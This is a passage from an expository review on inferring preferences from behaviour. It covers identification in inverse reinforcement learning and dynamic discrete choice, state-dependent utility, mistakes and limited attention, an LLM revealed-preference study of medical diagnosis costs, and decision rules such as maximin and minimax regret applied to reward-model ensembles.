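Hao and colleagues develop this idea for assumptions that economic theory often supplies, for example that payoffs rise with profitability or that costs rise in proportion to prices. Without such assumptions, the unknowns outnumber the equations by one for each state, plus one for the discount rate. Assumptions in the form of equalities can identify the discount rate or narrow it to a few values, while inequalities put bounds on it. The assumptions sometimes identify the discount rate even when they do not identify the payoffs.

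They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, corn followed corn about 40 percent of the time. For this group, they assumed that payoffs rise with market profitability, which bounded the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99 rather than estimate it, so they would treat these farmers as more patient than their choices suggest. This conclusion also depends on the rest of the model, including the distribution of the shocks.

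### Predictions that do not depend on the potential

The altered rewards gave a wrong prediction for the better engines, but they would give the right answer to some other questions. We can identify those questions with Gao's test, which checks whether a quantity is constant on every equivalence class. If the quantity differs between two members of a class, both values fit the same data, so the data cannot determine which is correct.

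The ambiguity tolerance of Skalse and colleagues is the same condition. An application tolerates the ambiguity when its output is constant on each class of rewards that generate the same data.

The two papers define the classes slightly differently. Skalse and colleagues put all rewards that generate the same data into one class, so a quantity that passes the test can be identified from unlimited data. Gao groups only the possibilities connected by transformations that preserve every assumption of the model. These classes can be smaller, so a quantity can be constant on each of them and still not be identified.

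We can apply the test to three changes in the engine example by comparing the share of worn engines that the manager replaces each month:

| Change | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| A payment of 1 for each replacement | 17% | 17% |
| A 20 percent cut in replacement costs | 17% | 50% |
| Better engines | 42% | 95% |

A payment of 1 adds the same known amount to both sets of rewards, so they still differ only by potential shaping. A 20 percent cut is worth 1 under the original rewards but 3 for a worn engine under the altered ones.

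Andriy Norets and Xun Tang (2014), among others, showed that predictions about known additions to payoffs do not depend on the payoff the researcher fixed in advance, but predictions about new transition probabilities generally do. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) gave general conditions that also cover changes to the available actions. According to Gao, they also warn that the choice of scale matters when the question is about the size of a value rather than about behaviour.

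The difference in value between two policies also stays the same, if the transition probabilities and discount rate do. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that we can calculate this difference using the log-probabilities as rewards. If we start with a worn engine and leave out the shocks, always keeping it is worth 12.6 more than replacing every engine once it is worn, whichever rewards we use. The two policies are worth 10 and −2.6 under the original rewards, 0 and −12.6 under the altered rewards, and −0.8 and −13.4 under the log-probabilities.

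This works because the potentials cancel along any path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. The potentials cancel only if the city evaluates the two policies with the manager's own discount rate. With a different rate, the difference between the policies could vary across the class.

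Van der Laan and colleagues also consider removing an action, as when a platform withdraws an option or a hospital restricts a list of treatments. The remaining actions have the same consequences as before, so the potentials still cancel. We can therefore predict how the person would behave with fewer options and how much they would gain or lose, measured in units of the shocks.

### Watching more than one environment

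If we could also watch the manager after the better engines arrive, his behaviour would show which prediction was right. For any potential to remain undetected, it must change the rewards by the same amounts in both environments. It adds 0.9Φ(worn) − Φ(new) to the reward for keeping an old-style new engine. For a better one, it adds 0.45Φ(worn) + 0.45Φ(new) − Φ(new). These are equal only if the two potentials are equal, which leaves nothing undetermined except a constant added to every reward. (We could try using different potentials in the two environments, but the actions whose consequences have not changed rule this out.)

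The second environment also makes the model testable. The two environments together give us four choice probabilities, while the rewards have only three free numbers apart from the constant. Some combinations of behaviour would therefore show that the manager was not following this model with the same rewards in both environments.

Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restated this condition in a form that is easier to check. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount rates of the two environments in a matrix with two columns for each state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) is one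 less than its total number of columns. In practice, researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for estimated transitions.

The second expert can sometimes work in the same environment as the first. If two managers have the same rewards but different known discount rates, their choices in our example identify the rewards up to a constant. The more patient manager puts more weight on the future, so comparing their choices reveals how much of each action's value comes from the future.

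In other cases, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the manager's reward also depends on the weather, and snow costs the company 3 a month whatever he does. This cost never affects his choices, so we can't infer it from them. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified when the state includes a variable that develops independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. They note that such variables, such as stock prices, are common in economics. The company would need to know the cost of snow if it were deciding whether to move its buses to a warmer city.

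They therefore also pursue the more modest goal of finding when rewards that fit two experts are good enough to train an agent for a third environment. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features can also help, because most potentials then produce rewards outside the permitted set, but the result is only as credible as the choice of features.

Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is designed to learn the reward and the potential as two separate functions from one environment. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy learned by an earlier method then failed completely, but the robot was able to learn a new way to crawl using the reward from adversarial IRL. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only under strong conditions, including that each action's result is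 certain and that the reward depends on the state alone. The second condition fails for the bus manager, because replacing an engine and keeping it have different costs in the same state.

A known payoff can sometimes replace these conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to readers of serialised fiction. Readers could stop at any chapter, and the researchers assumed that stopping gave a payoff of zero then and later. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope that the story would improve. They used the estimates to predict what would happen if the publisher charged for different chapters. A payoff of zero is easier to defend here than in many other settings, though a reader who stops may go on to another story.

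### Stating the normalization

Recent estimation methods make such assumptions explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* requires the researcher to specify a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor of Magnac and Thesmar, and equal weights with an average of zero make the rewards in each state add up to zero. The method first estimates the choice probabilities by ordinary classification, then uses regressions to find the single reward function that fits both those probabilities and the specified averages.

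For the old type of engine, making the rewards for keeping and replacing add up to zero gives 4.1 for keeping a new engine and −4.1 for replacing it, and 2.1 and −2.1 for a worn engine. These rewards fit the manager's behaviour perfectly, but they imply that a worn engine costs about half as much to replace as a new one. Using them to predict his behaviour with the better engines gives a replacement rate of 21 percent for worn engines, half the correct figure. Someone who knows how the rewards were normalized can trace the difference in replacement costs to the normalization.

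Van der Laan and colleagues use the same type of normalization when they need a single reward function, but they don't need one to compare policies in the original environment. Their estimators give confidence intervals and allow flexible machine-learning models of the choice probabilities and transitions. The intervals measure sampling error under the stated normalization. If the rewards did not actually sum to zero, more data would give a narrower interval around the wrong prediction for the better engines.

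The specified average can also come from evidence. In medicine, one set of records might show what doctors did and another how well patients fared under standard care. The average outcome for each type of patient is then the required average reward, if the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tested this approach in an experiment with 20 possible actions. Adding a separate sample of outcomes recovered the rewards more accurately than anchor-action methods that used only behaviour. The same approach could work for the bus company if its accounts showed the average monthly return on new and worn engines, including what it spent on replacements.

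## Wants, beliefs and mistakes: several unknowns behind one choice

To infer what people want from their choices, we also have to assume something about what they believe and how well they choose. John Rust, for example, assumed that Harold Zurcher knew how fast mileage builds up and planned without error. If Zurcher had expected his engines to wear out sooner than they did, or had planned badly, the same engine replacements would have implied different costs.

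### A bet on rain

Suppose a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays 2 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think the chance of rain is 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. She may instead think the chance is 1/2 and value money half as much in the rain, perhaps because she would spend it on a picnic.

More bets of this kind don't help, because they reveal only pk/(1 − p), where p is her probability of rain and k is the value of money to her in the rain relative to its value in dry weather. Here that quantity is 1/2, so a probability of 0.8 would also fit if money were worth an eighth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather.

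Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. For example, someone who buys generous health insurance may think illness is likely, or may expect to need money more when ill.

In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms under which a person's choices determine both a utility function and a unique probability for each event. The axioms require, among other things, that the person rank prizes the same way in every state. We can test this, and the person with the tickets passes, since she prefers more money in any weather. But the probabilities are unique only if we also adopt the convention that a prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this convention has no meaning in terms of choice, so no choice could refute it.

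*State-Dependent Utilities* notes that it may not even be clear which prizes to treat as constant in value. Suppose a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 pound if the government wins an election and one that pays 1 pound if it loses. A pound will buy 2 dollars if the government wins and 1 dollar if it loses. If we assume that a pound has the same value to the trader either way, the trader's probability of a win is 1/2. If we assume instead that a dollar has the same value either way, the probability is 1/3. Both descriptions fit all the trader's bets.

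Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms for preferences of this kind within Savage's framework. The probabilities are not unique, so the paper offers an economic argument for selecting one set. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) instead adds a second kind of choice, between lotteries that specify the chance of each combination of state and prize. For example, we could ask the person with the tickets which one she would want if the chance of rain were known to be 1/2. She would prefer the rain ticket if money keeps its value in the rain, and would be indifferent if it loses half. We can infer k from her answer and then use k to infer p from her real bets.

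According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), one earlier axiom system for such a scheme does not guarantee a unique answer because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, while another does guarantee one. Such a scheme is also hard to carry out, since nobody can set the chance of rain and the person has to imagine the lotteries.

### The same behaviour from opposite wants

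So far we have assumed that people choose well given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which is their term for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Three such explanations fit the worker who always steers a cart to dock A instead of dock B:

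| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | goes to A |
| Seeks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | goes to A |
| Goes to A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | goes to A |

A robot meant to help the worker should take carts to A under the first explanation and keep them away from A under the second. It has no reason to do anything under the third.

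Watching the worker in other buildings does not solve the problem. A second environment helped with the bus manager because we assumed that he planned well in both. But someone who seeks the lowest value of −R behaves in every environment exactly like someone who seeks the highest value of R. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour.

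A cautious policy does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that every policy a helper could follow does badly under some reward function. Its loss, compared with the best policy for that reward function, is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function.

A worker who plans perfectly to get the worst outcome seems contrived. One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward gives a program that outputs the behaviour, so an explanation can't be much simpler than the behaviour it explains.

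Some useless explanations come close to this minimum. For example, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assume the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour, and it implies that the person never makes a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation needs much more information. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, but judgments about this differ between cultures, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgments.

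If the realistic explanation is more complex than the useless ones, a preference for simplicity favours the useless ones. That premise is a conjecture, though it seems plausible. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because we could design one in which the realistic explanation is a single character long.

A preference for simpler explanations also does little to separate a realistic explanation from one that reverses both the reward and the planner, because the reversal adds only a few instructions. The original might have a slight advantage for being shorter, but more observations would not increase it.

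### Extra assumptions and extra data

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. For the worker, we might assume that people want something and usually choose better options over worse ones, which would leave only the first explanation in the table.

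Other researchers have tried more specific assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) allowed for a few known biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in one step and the reward in another, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

We could also ask people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many revised their choices to satisfy the axioms, which is good evidence that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

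But a person's answers are also behaviour, and a planner that gets everything backwards could give backwards answers, so we still have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Economists who study biased choices face the same problem, and one response is to stop looking for the wants behind the choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare directly in terms of choice, which avoids the question of whether a preference is a mental state. They consider a person's choices in many situations, which can differ in the options and in circumstances such as how the options are presented. They count option x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

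Suppose a shopper will pay up to 20 for headphones after seeing a low number and up to 30 after seeing a high one. Buying them for 15 makes him better off by this criterion, and buying them for 35 makes him worse off. At 25 the criterion gives no answer, because his choice depends on the number he saw.

This criterion never ranks options in a cycle. If coffee were better than tea, tea better than water and water better than coffee, we could offer the person all three drinks. Whichever one they picked, a better one would have been available, which contradicts the definition. The criterion therefore works even for people whose purchases violate GARP, as long as we know or can predict what they would choose from every finite menu.

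Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if a person is willing to choose an option from a menu, the criterion never ranks another option on that menu above it. Any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

However, the criterion may rank very few options when choices often conflict, and adding more situations can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to leave out situations in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence for leaving out a choice could come, for example, from a test of the person's knowledge or from neuroscience.

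Choices alone can't settle which situations to leave out. Suppose someone picks fruit when ordering a week ahead and cake when ordering on the day. We could ask them in advance which order should count, but their answer would be another choice made in advance, with the same possible bias as the early order.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that a choice counts in favour of the chosen option unless there is a good reason to disregard it. They need this assumption, which is something like a normative one, even though they don't have to separate rewards from planners.

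### Identifying the error first

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) try to recover a person's mistakes as well as her wants. They begin with bets where her wants are obvious, infer her beliefs from those bets, and use the beliefs to interpret her other choices.

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin give an example with a fair coin. After three heads in a row, a person is offered two bets on the next flip. One pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails, and the other pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails. She takes the first, although the second is better because its top prize is the same and its lower prize is 5 more. If she likes money and doesn't care about the coin itself, she must think tails is more likely. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she chooses correctly. She seems to believe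 the gambler's fallacy, that a side that hasn't come up for a while is due.

After three heads, she also prefers a gamble that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. This would make no sense if she knew the coin was fair, because the second gamble gives her the same chance of each fruit and more of it. But we know she expects tails, so we can infer that she is giving up some fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges. Her choice therefore reveals that she prefers oranges to apples, even though the gamble she chose is a bad way to get them.

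This method depends on knowing that money has the same value whichever way the coin lands. That is hard to doubt for a coin, but we didn't know whether money had the same value in rain and dry weather. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a procedure for measuring beliefs precisely. The person chooses between a chance 1 − r of winning a dollar if it rains and a chance r of winning a dollar if it stays dry, and we find the r at which she switches. If she thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 but values money half as much in the rain, she switches at 1/3, and we would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge a similar problem with investors, who may need money more when the stock market falls.

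People also make mistakes about their own future wants. In a 2002 experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, experienced heroin users said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated at the time would pay significantly less than those who were deprived, although they were choosing for the same future situation. Such people may underestimate how much their wants will change, an error called projection bias.

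Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a way to compare the benefit of a good in two states despite this bias, which is to measure it against something like retirement savings, whose value we can assume to be the same in both. They also have to assume that people understand their wants in at least some circumstances, for instance that hungry people know how good food is when they are hungry. The first assumption is close to Savage's convention, but it applies to one carefully chosen good rather than to every prize.

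Sometimes we can tell that a person has made a mistake but not which one. Suppose a pregnant woman expects and prefers to give birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or she may lack the self-control to do what she really wants, in which case her earlier preference is the better guide. The two explanations support opposite advice, so we need other evidence to tell which one applies.

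Kőszegi and Rabin argue that theories without mistakes also need such assumptions. Suppose someone always shares when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. Both motives are fully rational and lead to the same sharing, so her sharing alone can't show whether giving her the opportunity makes her better off.

### Options that nobody noticed

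A person may also choose well among the options they notice but miss others. Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data mix what people want with what they perceive. If we put no limits on what people could overlook, any preferences would fit any choices.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) adds the restriction that removing an option a person hasn't noticed does not change which other options they notice. This fits, for example, someone who looks only at the first page of search results or considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

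Suppose a customer chooses coffee when a café offers coffee, tea and water. When it offers only two of these, she chooses coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. Masatlioglu and colleagues give two explanations for these circular choices. She may like water best but overlook it whenever tea is available, or she may like coffee best but overlook it when the only alternative is water.

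Both explanations rank coffee above tea. When we remove tea from the full menu, she switches from coffee to water. If she hadn't noticed the tea, removing it would have changed nothing, so she must have noticed it and preferred coffee. In general, if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person prefers the original choice to the removed option. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that such comparisons, and the chains we can build from them, are all that the choices reveal about her preferences. The model is testable because it rules out choices for which these chains form a loop.

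Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would also rank tea above water here, because she never chooses water when tea is available. But if she likes water best and overlooks it, this ranking reverses her preference.

Masatlioglu and colleagues also give an example in which the two methods contradict each other. Suppose a supermarket sells croissants, muesli, bagels and cornflakes, and a shopper likes them in that order. She visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. Cornflakes and bagels always go there when they are in stock. Muesli cannot share the aisle with cornflakes because their boxes are too big to fit together, and croissants go there only if there is space left after the other products are placed.

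| Products in stock | Products in the first aisle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four | cornflakes, bagels | bagels |
| No cornflakes | muesli, bagels | muesli |
| No cornflakes or bagels | muesli, croissants | croissants |
| Only muesli and cornflakes | cornflakes | cornflakes |

She never chooses muesli when cornflakes are in stock, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks cornflakes above muesli. The attention model correctly ranks muesli above cornflakes. Removing the cornflakes changes her choice from bagels to muesli, so she prefers bagels to cornflakes. Removing the bagels as well changes her choice from muesli to croissants, so she prefers muesli to bagels, and therefore to cornflakes.

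Bernheim and Rangel could reply that we should leave out choices in which the shopper didn't know what was in stock. But we would need evidence from outside the choices to know that she didn't, whereas with the attention model we can infer it from the choices themselves. With that model, though, we can learn nothing from a perfectly consistent shopper's choices, because removing an unchosen product never changes what she chooses. She might have stable preferences, or she might notice only the product she buys. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives the ordinary revealed preference ranking for her.

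| Approach | What it recovers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | a ranking of some options | which choices should count |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | beliefs, mistakes and preferences | where wants are obvious, and what kind of mistake people make |
| Masatlioglu and colleagues | some preferences, and some of what people notice or miss | people pick the best option they notice, and unnoticed options don't affect attention |

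Conversely, if an experimenter pays people for correct answers, we may know their utility well enough to infer their cost of attention. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean developed a test for this in 2015. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that it is a special case of inequalities like Afriat's, with the cost of attention as the unknown instead of the utility function.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

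IRL researchers usually assume that people choose optimally or with simple random errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no behavioural model will ever be completely right, since a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. For each standard model, they therefore derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how people's actual behaviour may differ from the model without leading to wrong conclusions about the reward.

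Some errors in the model are harmless. For example, assuming the wrong amount of noise in the logit model changes only the unit of utility, so the best option stays the same.

Other small errors in the assumed model of choice can greatly distort estimates of utility. Suppose a judge follows the logit model except on 1 percent of occasions, when she picks at random. If the true utility gap between two options is 1, fitting the logit model to her choices gives an estimate of 0.99. If the true gap is 10, she would almost never choose the worse option without the random picks, but with them she chooses it about once in 200 comparisons. The estimated gap is then only 5.3, so a model that correctly describes 99 percent of her choices can underestimate her strongest preferences by almost half.

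A wrong discount rate can also lead to bad predictions. The bus manager's record with the old engines fits a discount rate of 0.5 as well as his true rate of 0.9. But if we assumed 0.5, with the same reward of −5 for replacement, we would predict that he replaces 13 percent of worn engines each month after the better engines arrive. He would actually replace 42 percent.

Skalse and Abate also review earlier evidence. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference, much as in the supermarket example. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested models of several human biases and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. These errors shrank as the model became more accurate, so an imperfect model can still help.

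### Measuring a language model's beliefs and costs separately

Researchers can ask a language model for a belief and a decision in separate conversations, as many times as they like. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study how models weigh different errors in medical diagnosis.

Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever the patient's true risk is above 20 percent. If it estimates risks correctly, it must treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But if it estimates a 20 percent risk as 50 percent, it treats the two errors as equally bad. As with the bet on rain, the choices alone don't reveal which explanation is right.

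Yamin and colleagues therefore first asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition. They then separately asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used a logit model to find the losses for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained the decisions. The unit of loss is arbitrary, as usual, so they reported only ratios.

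The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning. Newer models may behave differently.

The table shows how often each model's decision minimised its expected cost, given its stated probabilities and either the costs it claimed to use or the costs fitted to its decisions. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability in the prompt and refitted the costs.

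| Model | Claimed costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' descriptions of their own trade-offs were inaccurate. The descriptions generally gave more weight to missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than the models' decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not consistently make the descriptions more accurate.

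The fitted costs had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on certain tasks. A very low deferral cost explains such decisions well, but we learn little from it about how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

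The researchers then tested whether beliefs and costs contribute separately to a model's decisions. If they do, giving a model the correct probability should change its beliefs but not its costs. Predictions based on this assumption failed, correlating at −0.26 with the actual improvements in decisions. When the researchers refitted the costs to the decisions made with the correct probability, the correlation rose to 0.75. Including a probability in the prompt made the models act as if deferring had a higher cost. The fitted costs therefore describe a model's behaviour with one kind of prompt and may not apply to others.

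All of this assumes that the models act on probabilities close to the ones they state. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise of about 10 percent to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. These checks suggest that random errors have little effect, but they don't rule out consistent errors. If a model always acted on twice the probability it stated, a stated threshold of 20 percent would really be 40 percent, and the model would be treating a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, not 4 times.

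## Acting when many rewards fit the data

A developer whose data leave a set of rewards still has to choose one policy. Suppose two reward functions fit all the data, and three policies have these expected returns:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

A developer who trusts the first reward alone picks A, which is worth nothing if the second reward is correct. We can rule out some policies without knowing which reward is correct. For example, a fourth policy with a return of 5 under both rewards would be worse than C either way. Decision theorists say that C dominates this policy, and they agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. But none of A, B and C dominates another, so we need another rule to choose among them.

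### Averages, worst cases and regret

One rule is to give each reward a prior probability and pick the policy with the highest average return. With equal probabilities, A and B average 5 and C averages 6. If the first reward has a probability above 60 percent, A is best. More data of the same kind can't favour either reward, so the choice still depends on the prior.

Maximin needs no prior. It picks the policy with the best worst case, which is C, because A and B could each return 0 and C always returns 6.

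Minimax regret is also a worst-case rule, but it compares each policy with the best one for the same reward. The shortfall is the policy's regret. A has a regret of 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second, B has the reverse, and C has 4 under both. C has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule picks C.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. The treatment discussed earlier had a survival rate between 50 and 60 percent. If a second treatment's rate is between 30 and 90 percent, the maximin choice is the first treatment, because its worst case is better. The minimax regret choice is the second, because its survival rate could be at most 30 percentage points below the first's (30 against 60), while the first's could be as much as 40 points below the second's (50 against 90).

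A planner who can split the patients between the two treatments does better still. Manski shows that the minimax-regret split gives the second treatment to 40/(40 + 30), or 57 percent, of patients. This lowers the largest possible loss to about 17 points, whichever treatment turns out to be better.

Manski calls a choice like this a decision under ambiguity, in which the planner can list the possible states of the world but has no credible probabilities for them. He does not object to averaging over the states when a prior is credible. He argues that under ambiguity we can defend a choice among undominated options as reasonable but not as optimal.

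Climate policy is one example. Several dozen groups run climate models, and past data have not shown which model is best. Researchers usually combine the projections into one. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and compared policies by their maximum regret, counting both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

### Rewards without a common scale

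In the medical example, the planner is unsure about the facts but knows how to measure a loss, because a percentage point of survival is worth the same in every state. When we are unsure about the reward itself, each candidate reward may have its own unit and zero point.

Suppose the data do not determine the scale of a reward, and we multiply the second reward by ten. Under it, B now returns 100 and C returns 60. C's maximum regret rises to 40 while B's stays at 10, so the minimax-regret choice switches from C to B. The second reward still ranks the policies as before, so the rescaling would not affect a choice based on that reward alone.

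Adding a constant to every return is just as harmless for a single reward, but it can change the choice under maximin:

| Rule | Original returns | Second reward times 10 | Second reward plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the first reward | A | A | A |
| Average with equal probabilities | C | B | C |
| Maximin | C | C | A |
| Minimax regret | C | B | C |

Multiplying the second reward by ten leaves the maximin choice unchanged here only because A returns 0 under that reward. If A returned 1, the multiplication would raise its worst case to 10, and the maximin choice would switch to A.

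For the averaging rule, multiplying the second reward by ten has the same effect as raising its probability from 1/2 to 10/11. Choosing a scale is therefore much like choosing a prior, even if the developer thinks of it as a technical detail. If the developer leaves the scale open and allows every positive multiple of both rewards, all three policies have unlimited worst-case regret, so minimizing it doesn't favor any of them.

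The obvious convention of rescaling each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 makes the rule pick C again, but the choice then depends on policies nobody would use. Suppose we add a policy D that returns 0 under the first reward and −90 under the second. The range of the second reward grows from 10 to 100, so its rescaled regrets shrink by a factor of 10. A's maximum regret is now 0.1 and C's is 0.4, so the rule picks A.

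A normalization that was harmless for one reward therefore matters when we compare several. Liu and colleagues advise developers either to impose a normalization or to interpret a reward model only by the rankings it implies. Rankings are enough to find dominated policies. To go further, we need something whose value we have reason to treat as equal under every candidate reward, like the retirement savings that Kőszegi and Rabin used to compare a person's wants in two states.

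### Decision problems with imprecise rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to sequential problems where only upper and lower bounds on each action's reward are known. All the bounds are on one scale, so regrets are comparable. The set of possible rewards could also come from observed behaviour, as in IRL.

Their method alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of rewards. The second searches the whole set for the reward and rival policy that give this policy the most regret, and adds them to the list. In our example with the original scale, we could start with only the first reward on the list and choose A. The search would find the second reward, under which B beats A by 10. With both rewards on the list, we would choose C. A new search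 would find no regret above 4, so we could stop.

No policy can beat the chosen one by more than the final figure under any reward in the set. Computing that figure exactly takes much longer as the number of states grows. An approximate search was much faster, and its average error was well under 10 percent.

### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can list every reward that fits a language model's comparison data, so developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. They train the policy on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

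These rules also have the problem of scale. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a prompt 3 and 2, and another scores them 1 and 4. If we rank each answer by its lowest score, the second answer wins, 2 to 1. Adding 4 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become 3 and 2, so the first answer wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when reward models have different prompt constants. They dealt with this by pushing the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero.

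Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays for moving away from the ensemble's distribution. If τ is the price, the answer's score after the worst such shift is

−τ ln E[e^(−r/τ)],

where r is the score from a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. With a very high price this is the average, and with a price near zero it is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ.

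Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| τ | Formula | Average minus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below that of any member of the ensemble. A developer who uses this penalty assumes that the scores are roughly normal, which they are not here. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because five or so members are too few to estimate anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent with five members.

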